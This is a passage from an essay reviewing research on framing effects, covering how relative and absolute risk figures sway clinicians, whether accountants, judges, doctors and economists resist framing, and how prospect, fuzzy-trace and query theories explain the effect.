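If physicians had been overestimating the baseline, learning that it was only 7.8% should have lowered their ratings. Instead, the ratings rose slightly, though not significantly. On both scales, physicians who read the relative reduction with its baseline gave ratings about 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read the absolute description, nearly twice the effect in large replications of the disease problem.

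The descriptions were not quite equivalent, since a fall from 7.8% to 6.3% is a cut of 19.2%, not 20.3%. But the difference is less than one death per thousand patients and can hardly explain the result. Sample size is a bigger concern. Marcatto and colleagues calculated that 27 physicians per group would give them a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (a d of 0.5), but the standard formula requires about 105. With around 30 per group, they had about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of adding the baseline. They did establish that a substantial framing effect can remain when the baseline is stated.

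Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, pools 35 studies of health professionals and the public. Relative risk reductions were 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive than absolute ones (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81), and the review found no differences between professionals and consumers. Absolute reductions and numbers needed to treat were about equally persuasive, as they should be, since each is a simple conversion of the other. None of the studies measured behaviour, so the pooled figure describes what people said they would do.

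### Mistaking a relative figure for an absolute one

A doctor who knows the baseline might still overrate the drug by taking "reduces deaths by 20%" to mean that it saves 20 patients in 100. In 2020 the commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration made this mistake about plasma therapy for COVID-19, describing a 35% relative reduction in deaths as 35 lives saved per 100 patients. The absolute reduction was about 3%.

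Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 542 American clinicians, mostly physicians, for *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*. One scenario described a man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The median estimate of his risk of a stroke in the coming year was 5% without treatment, and the median estimate of the chance that the blood thinner warfarin would prevent one was 50%. The chance of preventing a stroke can't be larger than the chance of having one, but 70% of the clinicians gave a benefit larger than the risk. The evidence put the absolute benefit between 0.2% and 1%, and the relative reduction in risk between 39% and 50%.

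The clinicians may have taken "What is the chance that warfarin will prevent a stroke?" to mean "If he were going to have a stroke, what is the chance that warfarin would stop it?", to which 50% is a good answer. But the researchers asked what the clinicians would tell the patient, and a patient who hears "50%" may well take it as his own chance of benefiting. Clinicians who gave higher figures also reported recommending warfarin to more of their similar patients (correlation 0.46).

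Morgan and colleagues conclude that clinicians can convert a relative risk reduction into an absolute one in the abstract, because they did better on a question that gave them a 3% baseline risk and a 33% relative reduction. Even on that question, the median answer was that treating 100 patients would help two. The correct answer is one, and a quarter of the clinicians answered 20 or more.

Clinicians can misunderstand absolute numbers too. The most recent trial here, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, gave 101 Brazilian dentists a scenario in which four in 100 patients with gum disease would lose several teeth if untreated. Treatment reduced this to three, and adding antibiotics reduced it to two. One group read these numbers, while the other read the 4% baseline with relative reductions of 25% and 50%. Only 31% of the first group and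 25% of the second correctly stated how many patients in 100 would benefit for both treatments.

The two formats led to different mistakes, though. Dentists who misread the relative figures often answered 25 and 50. Those who misread the absolute numbers often answered 97 and 98, crediting the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway. This may be why the usual effect reversed. On a scale from 1 to 10, dentists rated treatment without antibiotics at 6.1 when they read absolute numbers and 4.5 when they read relative reductions. Their willingness to recommend antibiotics did not differ significantly. So relative figures do not always make a treatment look better. The direction of the effect can depend on which mistake readers make, which can depend on exactly what the report prints.

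### Percentages and frequencies

Violence risk allows a cleaner comparison, because a percentage can be converted into a frequency without a baseline. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that clinicians were more likely to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital when they read that "20 out of 100 patients" would be violent than when they read that violence was "20% likely." The proposed explanation is that readers can picture a frequency more easily, by imagining the 20 patients who attack someone.

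*Communicating Violence Risk*, which summarises that finding, describes a follow-up with 226 experienced psychologists who had a professional interest in forensic work. If frequencies influence decisions by evoking mental pictures, a vivid description of the violence should have the same influence. Both made decisions more cautious, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. These psychologists presumably have the most practice at judging violence risk, so the result seems to count against the idea that relevant experience protects against framing. However, a direct test of whether they differed from the other psychologists is still needed.

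The frequency made physicians more cautious in the cervical screening case too. People understand frequencies better than percentages when interpreting diagnostic and screening tests, by 0.69 standard deviations in the studies that Cochrane pooled. The format that readers understand better may therefore also make them more cautious.

### Printing several formats together

Physicians need relative figures as well as absolute ones, because a treatment's relative effect is often similar in patients at high and low risk, whereas its absolute effect depends on the patient's baseline risk. If a drug cuts deaths by a third, it lowers a 12% risk of death by four percentage points and a 0.6% risk by 0.2. A doctor who knows only that the drug lowered the average trial participant's risk by two points can't work out either reduction. *Relative risk reduction is not enough*, a 2026 article on heart and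 kidney trials, therefore recommends that journals print the absolute reduction, number needed to treat and baseline risk beside the relative figure, and specify the period they cover.

Physicians seem to respond more to the figures they are shown than to figures they could calculate from them. In Marcatto and colleagues' trial, adding the baseline to the relative reduction gave physicians enough information to calculate the absolute reduction, but they rated the drug as highly as they did without the baseline. In Geneva, 69.8% of doctors favoured the drug when they saw all the formats, including both mortality rates, compared with 93.8% when they saw the relative figure alone. The trials differed in other ways, however, and no one has shown that the lower percentage is the right one.

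Harms should be stated on the same scale as benefits. If the new drug raises the rate of digestive trouble from 10% to 15%, a summary that reads "a third fewer deaths, with digestive trouble up by five percentage points" is accurate, but it makes the benefit look large by using relative terms and the harm look small by using absolute ones. In absolute terms, the drug prevents two deaths and causes five cases of digestive trouble per 100 patients.

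CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both relative and absolute effects for yes-or-no outcomes such as death. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (2026), reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials do so, and that absolute measures are usually the ones missing.

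## Are experts less affected than other people?

In most direct comparisons, experts respond to the frame about as much as everyone else. The Geneva doctors, for example, reacted as strongly as their patients. In a few studies experts were less affected, but most of these used small samples or loose comparisons.

"Expertise" covers several advantages that usually come together, which makes this question harder to answer. A doctor is probably better than most people at arithmetic, knows more about drugs, and has treated many patients. Each advantage might protect against framing for a different reason. People who are good with numbers can quickly convert a survival rate into a mortality rate and consider both. People who know the field may already have a view about which option is better, so they need to rely less on the wording. People who make many decisions and soon learn how each turned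 out may notice that a certain kind of wording keeps misleading them.

### Skill with numbers

Accountants calculate for a living, and their training covers expected value, the average outcome of a gamble. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) compared 259 certified public accountants, who had practised for 11 years on average, with 648 college students.

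Each person answered a disease problem and a business problem, one in the gain frame and the other in the loss frame. Because the problems had different subjects, people were unlikely to notice the change of frame. The instructions also said that every number was exact, so that nobody would take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200." These percentages chose the gamble:

| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap |
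|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 42.4% | 78.3% | 35.9 points |
| Students | 29.6% | 64.5% | 34.9 points |

The accountants gambled more than the students in both frames, but the frame shifted the two groups by almost the same amount, and the expertise-by-frame interaction was not significant (p = 0.85). The framing effect was also similar when measured as an odds ratio (4.9 for accountants and 4.3 for students). Accountants were slightly more confident in their choices (3.33 against 3.09 on a five-point scale), and this difference was mainly in the loss frame.

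About half of the accountants (49%) either gambled both times or chose the sure option both times. The rest were not necessarily inconsistent, because someone might reasonably gamble with money but not with lives. However, different attitudes to money and lives can't explain why most people who switched took the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame, whichever problem was in the gain frame. Among the accountants, 113 switched in this direction and only 20 did the reverse. Among students, the numbers were 301 and 75.

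Another possibility is that people have the necessary skill but answer too quickly to use it. Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and predict that people who check their first answers are less susceptible to framing. To measure this habit, Reyna and colleagues used the cognitive reflection test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

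| Puzzles solved | Students' gap | Accountants' gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 points | 33 points |
| One | 38 points | 30 points |
| Two | 36 points | 56 points |
| Three | 44 points | 25 points |

Among the students, those who solved all three puzzles showed the largest framing effect, the opposite of what dual-process theories predict. The accountants' results are harder to interpret. Reyna and colleagues describe the effect in this group as roughly constant, apart from the peak at two puzzles. But it was smallest among the accountants who solved all three, so the best reasoners among them may have been somewhat less susceptible. Much of the variation is probably chance, since each row contains only about 50 to 80 accountants and there is no obvious reason for the effect to fall by more than half between two puzzles and three.

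The accountants and students did equally well on the puzzles. About a third of each group solved all three, compared with 17% of people in 35 earlier studies. Solving the puzzles takes some arithmetic, so these students were probably good with numbers too, although Reyna and colleagues did not test numeracy directly. The comparison shows that accounting training and experience add little protection against framing effects for people who are already good at such puzzles. It provides less evidence about how people who are good with numbers differ from people who are bad with them.

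Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and decision making*, addressed that question more directly by giving 100 students a numeracy test. The students also rated the exam performance of five other students on a scale from −3 to 3. Some read, for example, that Emily had answered 74% of the questions correctly, and others read that she had answered 26% incorrectly. Students gave higher ratings when they saw the percentage correct, but the difference was smaller among the more numerate students. This remained true after Peters and colleagues controlled for self-reported scores on the SAT, a college admissions test.

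The two studies' results may differ because arithmetic is more useful for judging Emily than for the disease problem. A reader who subtracts 26 from 100 knows that Emily got 74% right, and can rate her as if the report had said so. Someone who works out that 400 deaths means 200 survivors still has to decide whether to gamble, and further calculation won't help because both options save the same number of people on average.

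A later experiment with 108 marketing students at the University of Iowa gives this explanation some support. The students stated their preferences in several problems modelled on the disease problem, then rated the sure option and the gamble separately. Rating the sure option by itself is a case of attribute framing. On a scale from −3 to 3, the less numerate students rated it at 0.73 in the gain frame and −0.54 in the loss frame. The more numerate students rated it at 0.35 and −0.05, not a significant difference. When students chose between the two options, numeracy did not significantly change the effect of the frame.

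This contrast is weaker than it looks. The effect of numeracy on ratings was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the researchers dropped two of the five problems from that analysis because the frame did not affect choices in them. In the remaining three, more numerate students also tended to show a smaller framing effect on choices (p = 0.07). Numeracy may reduce the framing effect on both ratings and choices, but more on ratings.

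Other results from Reyna and colleagues suggest that good reasoners do use arithmetic when it favours one option. All participants also chose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The gamble pays $1.39 million on average. Among accountants, 46% of those who had solved no puzzles took the gamble, compared with 65% of those who had solved all three. The difference was smaller among students (54% and 59%).

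Skill with numbers can also cause errors. Reyna and colleagues describe a bet that offers 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and otherwise pays nothing. People find the bet more attractive if they lose 5 cents whenever they don't win, even though this makes the bet worse, and the effect is larger among more numerate people. Peters and colleagues argue that numerate people are quicker to compare numbers and have stronger feelings about the comparison, so winning $9 seems better to them when the alternative is losing 5 cents than when it is winning nothing.

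### Knowledge of the field

The comparison between accountants and students also tests whether field knowledge protects against framing. If it does, the accountants should have had a larger advantage over the students on the business problem than on the disease problem. The framing effect was somewhat smaller for the business problem, but the reduction was similar in both groups (p = 0.87 for the difference).

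Judges have a different kind of expertise, since their job is to weigh competing descriptions of the same events. In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) gave 1,186 judges at educational conferences questionnaires about hypothetical cases. Most of the article's eight experiments compare different events, so they don't test invariance. In one, 30% of judges found age discrimination when a college had fired a 61-year-old employee, compared with 14% when it had declined to hire him. A judge could reasonably think that taking a job away from someone is worse than not offering them one.

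Two of the experiments adapted the disease problem and came much closer to equivalence. In one, 113 bankruptcy judges chose between two plans for reorganising a failing business whose unsecured creditors stood to lose $600,000. The safe plan was described either as paying them $200,000 for certain (the gain frame) or as leaving $400,000 unpaid (the loss frame). The risky plan had a one-third chance of paying everything and a two-thirds chance of paying nothing. In the gain frame, 91.8% of judges chose the safe plan, compared with 73.3% in the loss frame. Bankruptcy judges make decisions of this kind in their ordinary work.

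In another study, 213 federal judges considered a lawsuit against a drug company. The company had chosen a vaccine that would save 200 of 600 people over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the case described lives saved, 91% of judges thought the company had made the appropriate choice, compared with 74% when it described deaths. The two versions also worded the plaintiffs' argument differently, which could have caused part of the shift.

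These gaps of about 17 and 18 points are smaller than the 25 or so typical of disease-type problems in the general population. However, fewer than one judge in ten favoured the gamble in the gain frame, and with a baseline that low, the comparison depends on the scale. The odds ratios are 4.1 for the bankruptcy case (d = 0.78) and 3.8 for the vaccine case (d = 0.73). By that measure, the judges were at least as susceptible as the people in large replications of the disease problem (d of about 0.6). Neither experiment included laypeople, so it isn't possible to say which comparison is fairer.

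Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that some judges may have read "$200,000 will be paid" as "at least $200,000 will be paid," and "$400,000 will remain unpaid" as "at least $400,000 will remain unpaid." The safe plan would then be better in the gain frame than in the loss frame, and the judges would have been right to treat the two versions differently. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the accountants' instructions ruled out that reading and they still showed a large effect.

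The main evidence that judges are less susceptible than other people comes from a study that Rachlinski and Wistrich published with Chris Guthrie in 2001. Judges advised one side in a copyright dispute over $200,000. The plaintiff had a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $50,000 in legal fees. Some judges advised the plaintiff on an offer of $60,000, and others advised the defendant on a demand for $140,000. In both cases, settling was $10,000 better than the average result of a trial for the side being advised. Of the judges advising the plaintiff, 40% supported settling, compared with 25% of those advising the defendant. The odds ratio is 2.0, and Rachlinski and Wistrich say the effect was smaller than among other people who had considered similar problems.

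This comparison between studies is weak evidence that judges have some protection from framing. It also isn't strictly about equivalent descriptions, because the judges were advising people in different circumstances. A plaintiff who settles gains $60,000, while a defendant who settles loses $140,000. A judge who thinks a defendant facing a ruinous bill has more reason to gamble hasn't been misled by the wording.

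Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt that competing frames cancel out when each side in court describes the case in its own terms. In about a third of cases at least one party has no lawyer, and judges decide some matters, such as applications for search warrants, after hearing from only one side. Rachlinski and Wistrich also report that lawyers are at least as susceptible to framing as judges are, so lawyers may not notice that a frame needs correcting.

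Intelligence officers seem to be more susceptible to framing than students. In 2014, Reyna and three colleagues gave 30 risky-choice problems to intelligence officers, college students and adults who had finished college. The officers showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults were generally less affected than the officers, so age alone is unlikely to explain the result. Reyna attributes the officers' larger effects to experience, because fuzzy-trace theory predicts that experienced people rely more on the gist of a problem than on its exact numbers.

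But intelligence agencies select their staff, so the officers may have differed from the other adults before they joined. The accountants were also experienced professionals, and they showed no sign of a larger effect. Experience didn't remove the framing effect in either study, but the evidence that it increases the effect comes only from the officers.

### Choosing for other people

Unlike most participants in framing experiments, experts usually decide for someone else. Even the physicians in the lung cancer experiment chose as if they were the patients. Some earlier research, mostly on students and other laypeople, found that framing affects people less when they choose for others.

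*(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this on Norwegian employees and leaders. Some participants chose for themselves, and others chose for a client or colleague. Everyone answered the same problem in both frames, in random order, and rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the safe option) to 9 (strongly for the risky one).

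| Participants | Problem | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| 237 local government staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| 239 hospital staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| 590 employees and leaders from various organisations | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 |

The loss frame made people significantly more willing to take risks in all four experiments, but only by 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations, about a quarter to a third of the effect in large replications of the disease problem. The within-participants design, which encourages people to repeat their first answer, is a more likely explanation for the small effect than professional experience. The first three problems concerned the participants' own line of work, but the fourth group answered a general problem unrelated to any particular job,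 and the frame affected them by about the same amount.

The framing effect did not differ significantly in any of the experiments between people choosing for themselves and people choosing for others. The financial advisers said they relied less on intuition when choosing for a client than for themselves (5.01 against 5.74 on a nine-point scale), but the frame affected them no less, and possibly more. Judging by Mayiwar's figures, it shifted advisers by about 0.6 points when they chose for a client and by less than 0.1 when they chose for themselves, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

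Mayiwar planned the sample sizes around much larger effects, so these null results don't rule out a difference. The experiment with 590 people gives the most precise estimate. It is good evidence that choosing for a colleague doesn't remove the framing effect, but doing so could still halve it. All the choices were hypothetical, and nobody had to explain a bad result to a real client.

### Practice with feedback

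Long experience doesn't always provide useful feedback. A bankruptcy judge may learn how a business fared under the plan she confirmed, but not how it would have fared under the plan she rejected. She also never finds out whether she would have made a different choice if the lawyers had worded their descriptions of the plans differently.

Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether judges' experience affected their responses in two of their experiments. One concerned a developer who lost either water rights or an option to buy them, and the other a patient who either lost his sight or missed the chance to regain it. More experienced judges were just as sensitive as less experienced ones to the difference between a loss and a missed gain. Neither experiment used strictly equivalent descriptions, so the evidence about equivalence framing is indirect.

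The best evidence that practice helps comes from a field experiment on people who study this kind of behaviour professionally. *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?* (Gächter, Orzen and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran while helping to organise a conference for experimental economists in Nottingham. Faculty members paid $195 if they registered by 10 July 2006 and $245 after that, and doctoral students paid $50 less in each case. The acceptance email reminded half of the participants that they could get a discount until that date, and the other half that the fee would include a penalty after it. The participants did not know that the email was part of an experiment.

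These percentages registered early:

| | Discount email | Penalty email |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty members (75) | 88% | 81% |
| Doctoral students (45) | 67% | 93% |

The students were 26 percentage points more likely to register early if they had read about a penalty (p = 0.045). The frame made no significant difference to faculty members (p = 0.51), who were slightly less likely to register early after reading about a penalty. The effect was also not significant in the whole sample. Gächter and colleagues conclude that junior economists are prone to framing effects and senior ones are not.

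Gächter and colleagues also tested the interaction, which was significant at the 5% level, but the result depends on very few people. Six of the 18 students who received the discount email registered late, compared with two of the 27 who received the penalty email. If one of those six had registered on time, the p-value for the effect on students would have risen from 0.045 to about 0.10.

It is also unclear whether experience caused the difference. Fifty dollars matters more to most doctoral students than to most professors, and some professors can probably charge the fee to a grant. Students may therefore have read the sentence about the fee more closely. The emails also used goal framing, which usually has little effect on anyone.

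Even so, registering for a conference is a good example of practice with feedback. Senior academics have done it many times, and anyone who misses a deadline sees the higher price at once. This fits the economist John List's 2003 finding that experienced traders were less prone to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it. However, the endowment effect is different from framing, and List's result may arise partly because traders who are bad at judging value stop trading.

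Legal experience did not prevent a framing effect in a similar case about prices. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe an earlier study in which 38 administrative law judges in New York City considered a landlord's payment system. When the landlord added a $50 surcharge for paying rent by credit card, 47% thought the system unfair. When the landlord offered a $50 discount for paying in cash, only 5% did. That is about nine judges compared with one, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the economists, the judges were giving an opinion about fairness and had no money at stake.

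### What the comparisons can rule out

Researchers have found framing effects among philosophers and politicians too, but showing that experts respond to a frame is easier than showing that they respond as much as other people. Only a few studies tested both groups on the same problem and reported enough detail to estimate the difference between them. In this table, a negative difference means that the frame affected experts less:

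| Experts | Compared with | Experts' gap | Others' gap | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | College students | 36 points | 35 points | 1 (−8 to 10) |
| Geneva doctors | Patients | 42 points | 38 points | 4 (−5 to 14) |
| Senior economists | Doctoral students | −7 points | 26 points | −33 (−62 to −4) |

If expertise had halved the framing effect, the difference would have been about −17 for the accountants and −19 for the doctors. Both confidence intervals exclude these values but allow a modest benefit, such as a reduction of a fifth for the accountants or an eighth for the doctors. The interval for the economists is so wide that senior economists could be almost completely protected from the effect or barely protected.

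The two more precise comparisons also have limitations. The accountants' counterparts were unusually good at puzzles, and the Geneva patients were probably better with numbers than most. Less able comparison groups might have shown larger framing effects and made the experts look better. The Geneva gaps also depend on the relative format, which wasn't strictly equivalent to the others.

The physicians in Roswarski's study, who also seem to have done better than students, saw life expectancies that favoured surgery. The senior economists also had a reason to prefer one option, since registering early saved them $50 whichever email they received. In the disease problem and the bankruptcy case, however, both options have the same average result, so experts can't use their knowledge to identify the better one. Experiments with this design may therefore underestimate how well experts resist framing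 when they have good reason to prefer one option.

Some evidence also counts against this explanation. Many of the Geneva doctors presumably thought that preventing two deaths per 100 patients was worth some digestive trouble, yet the switch from survival to mortality rates affected them about as much as it affected patients. To settle the question, researchers would need to give experts and laypeople two sets of problems, one with evenly matched options and one in which experts agree on the better option, and test whether the experts' advantage is larger in the second set.

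## Why do frames move people who can do the arithmetic?

Accountants respond to a frame about as much as students do, so the effect probably doesn't come from an inability to calculate. Psychologists have proposed several explanations that don't involve arithmetic mistakes. In prospect theory, the frame changes how much people value the outcomes. In fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce the numbers to a simple contrast, such as "some die" against "none die," and the frame determines which contrast they see. In query theory, the frame changes which reasons come to mind first.

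### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, divides a choice into two phases. People first form a picture of the options that includes a reference point, the neutral outcome from which they count gains and losses. They then evaluate the options as pictured. In the disease problem, "saved" suggests a reference point of 600 deaths, so that every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests a reference point of no deaths, so that every death is a loss.

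A value function converts each gain or loss into a subjective value. As Tversky and Kahneman describe it, the function flattens as amounts grow, so the difference between gaining $100 and gaining $200 feels larger than the difference between gaining $1,100 and gaining $1,200. The function also flattens for losses, but it is steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion.

A common formula sets the value of gaining x at x^0.88 and the value of losing x at −λx^0.88. The power of 0.88 produces the flattening, and λ, a number greater than 1, produces the loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the power in 1992 from choices between money gambles, so applying it to lives is only an illustration. With λ left out and the probabilities taken at face value, the disease problem works out as follows:

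| Frame | Sure programme | Gamble | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200^0.88 = 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 93 | Sure programme |
| Loss | −(400^0.88) = −195 | −(2/3 × 600^0.88) = −186 | Gamble |

The preference flips because 600 lives count for less than three times as much as 200. In the gain frame, the gamble is worth as much as saving 172 people for certain. In the loss frame, it is as bad as 378 certain deaths, which would leave 222 survivors. The sure programme leaves 200 survivors in both frames, so people prefer it in the gain frame and prefer the gamble in the loss frame.

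Loss aversion plays no part in this result, though popular accounts often cite it as the cause. The gain frame contains no losses, and in the loss frame λ multiplies the values of both options equally. With λ at 2.25, the 1992 estimate, the gamble is still better, at −418 compared with −439.

Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for moderate and large ones. Underweighting a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths makes the gamble look even better in the loss frame. The weights strengthen the flip, but the curve of the value function is enough to produce it on its own.

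Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea of a reference point with easy sums. They asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and then to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Another 128 people imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500. Yet 72% of the first group took the sure option, compared with 36% of the second.

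Tversky and Kahneman showed both versions of the disease problem to the same people and discussed the inconsistency in their answers with them. Many still wanted the safe option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths, even though they also wanted to be consistent. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to a visual illusion in which one of two equal lines still looks longer after you have measured both. On this view, an accountant can confirm that the two versions are equivalent and still find a different option appealing in each.

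Prospect theory gives no reason to expect skill with numbers to protect people from framing effects. Its value function describes how much people care about outcomes, and someone who does the arithmetic perfectly can still care less about the six-hundredth life than about the first. Experts would be protected only if they had learned to restate every problem in the same form or to rank options by their average outcomes.

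### Why lung cancer is a different pattern

In the lung cancer problem, reading about deaths made people avoid the immediate risk. The calculation above doesn't explain this, because it compares a sure outcome with a gamble that has the same average, and here patients may die early or late under either treatment. The choice depends instead on how large each difference between the treatments seems.

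Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, that removing the 10% risk of early death looms larger than the equivalent rise in survival, follows from the value function if readers think of the figures as numbers of people. Ten deaths are close to the reference point of zero, where the curve is steep, but the step from 90 survivors to 100 is far along it, where the curve is flatter. The same formula gives these differences in value between the treatments:

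| Date | Survival frame | Mortality frame |
|---|---|---|
| During or just after treatment | Radiation ahead by 5.1 | Radiation ahead by 7.6 |
| One year | Radiation ahead by 4.7 | Radiation ahead by 5.3 |
| Five years | Surgery ahead by 7.1 | Surgery ahead by 6.3 |

The mortality frame favours radiation at every date. It enlarges radiation's early advantage and shrinks surgery's later one.

This explanation is less secure than the one for the disease problem. A patient has only one operation, so the figures are also probabilities, and for probabilities the theory implies the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman assume that the decision weights of complementary chances, such as 10% and 90%, add up to no more than 1, so removing a 10% risk can't carry more weight than raising a 90% chance to certainty. The explanation works only if the physicians pictured 100 patients rather than their own odds,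 which the phrase "of 100 people" may have encouraged.

### Fuzzy-trace theory

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory from research on memory. Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, explains that people store information in two forms at once, as a verbatim record of the exact words and numbers and as the gist, or essential meaning. Adults prefer to base decisions on the simplest gist that distinguishes the options. They first compare the options as some versus none, then as more versus less if that doesn't settle the choice, and use exact quantities only if they have to.

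In the gain frame of the disease problem, the sure programme saves some people, and the gamble saves either some or none. Most people believe that saving some is better than saving none, so they choose the sure programme. In the loss frame, some people die under the sure programme, and either some or none die under the gamble. Since it is better that nobody dies, most people choose the gamble.

In this theory, adults also use the exact numbers to estimate what each option is worth on average, and their choices shift when one average is clearly better. But the averages in the disease problem are equal, so even an accountant chooses by the gist.

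The key tests delete part of the gamble's description. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that in prospect theory, an outcome of zero adds nothing to an option's value. Deleting "a 2/3 chance that no people are saved" should therefore not change the framing effect. Under fuzzy-trace theory, the same deletion should remove the effect, because readers no longer see the word "no" that creates the contrast. Deleting the other half of the gamble should enlarge the effect, because only the contrast remains.

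Reyna reports that experiments have repeatedly found this pattern. In the versions she describes, an introduction supplied the missing part, so nobody had to guess it. DeKay found the same pattern in his large sample of US adults. These percentages chose the gamble:

| Description of the gamble | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 48% | 24 points |
| Zero outcome deleted | 37% | 30% | −7 points |
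| Nonzero outcome deleted | 11% | 82% | 71 points |

The small reversal in the middle row may be due to chance, since only about 60 people read each of those versions. The 71-point gap is nearly three times the standard gap, although the amounts at stake were the same.

Reyna and Brainerd also removed the numbers. People chose between saving some people and a gamble that might save some or none. The framing effect was larger than when the numbers were present. This is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on how people perceive quantities, and it suggests that the effect doesn't depend on arithmetic.

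Neither fuzzy-trace theory nor prospect theory explains all the findings. When the sure programme mentions both the 200 who are saved and the 400 who are not, fuzzy-trace theory predicts no framing effect, because the contrasts on each side cancel out. DeKay still found a gap of 10 points. Prospect theory makes no clear prediction here, because it doesn't specify how people value a phrase like "400 people will not be saved."

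DeKay had more success with a revised version of Tombu and Mandel's explicated valence account, in which people compare how positive or negative each description sounds. In the revised version, "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved." On a scale from −1 for the worst description to +1 for the best, DeKay estimated the milder phrase at −0.23. The complete sure programme then averages about 0.39 in the gain frame and −0.39 in the loss frame, while the gamble averages zero in both. DeKay chose the −0.23 to fit his own data, but the revised account also fitted two earlier samples better than the versions of fuzzy-trace theory he tried.

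To rule out the "at least 200" reading, Mandel added the word "exactly" and found a smaller framing effect, but the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong framing effect.

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that framing effects can grow with experience, which is the boldest of the three theories' predictions about experts. Reyna bases this partly on studies of children. Young children weigh risks against rewards in a roughly numerical way and show no framing effect when the experimenter lays the losses out in front of them. The effect appears as they get older, even though their arithmetic is improving.

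Other errors of meaning also become more common with age. When young children are told that Paul is a friend of Harry and Harry is a friend of Sam, they correctly answer that Paul need not be a friend of Sam. Older children more often conclude that he is, because they know more about how friendships work. Reyna argues that professionals also come to rely more on meaning and less on detail as they move from novice to expert. This usually improves their decisions, but it also exposes them to errors when two descriptions of the same facts have different gists.

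### Query theory

According to query theory, people evaluate options by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "What is good about the sure programme?" and then "What is good about the gamble?" The frame influences which option people consider first. Answering the first question makes it harder to think of answers to the next, so they find more reasons for the first option and tend to choose it.

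Wall, Crookes and colleagues tested this in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (2020), using a disease problem involving 720 people. Before choosing, 170 participants typed their thoughts one at a time, and afterwards they marked which option each thought supported. In the gain frame they listed, on average, 1.2 more thoughts for the sure programme than for the gamble, compared with 0.4 more in the loss frame. They also tended to list those thoughts earlier, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). In a later study with a more vivid problem, both differences were clear.

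Wall and colleagues used the vivid problem to check whether frames work by upsetting people. It described children with Ebola and included a photograph of either a recovering child or a coffin. Participants rated 19 emotions before and after choosing, but changes in these ratings did not predict their choices.

People who already lean towards an option may list reasons for it first, so thought lists can't show that the order of reasons causes the choice. Wall and colleagues therefore told another 534 people which option to argue for first. For half of them, the order matched the frame, with the sure programme first in the gain frame and the gamble first in the loss frame. The framing effect in this half had an odds ratio of about 5.8 (d = 0.97). The other half argued in the opposite order, and the odds ratio was about 2.0 (d = 0.39). The vivid problem gave almost the same results.

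*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined 27 papers on risky choices, choices between earlier and later rewards, and choices between options with several features. Frames affected the order in which people listed reasons (d = 0.34), and the order and content of those reasons accounted for part of the frames' effect on choice. Changing the order reduced the framing effect from 0.92 to 0.39.

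These results don't establish that listing reasons in a better order removes more than half of the ordinary framing effect. In Wall and colleagues' experiments, the larger figure came from people who had been told to argue in the order that suited the frame, which probably strengthened its effect. If the other studies made the same comparison, 0.92 overstates the effect on people left to think for themselves, which is nearer 0.6 for the disease problem.

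The comparison also changes the frame and the order together. To isolate the frame, we can compare the two frames among people who all argued for the sure programme first, and then among people who all argued for the gamble first. The framing effects in these two comparisons must average 0.68, the mean of 0.97 and 0.39, so the frame had about its usual effect when everyone listed reasons in the same order.

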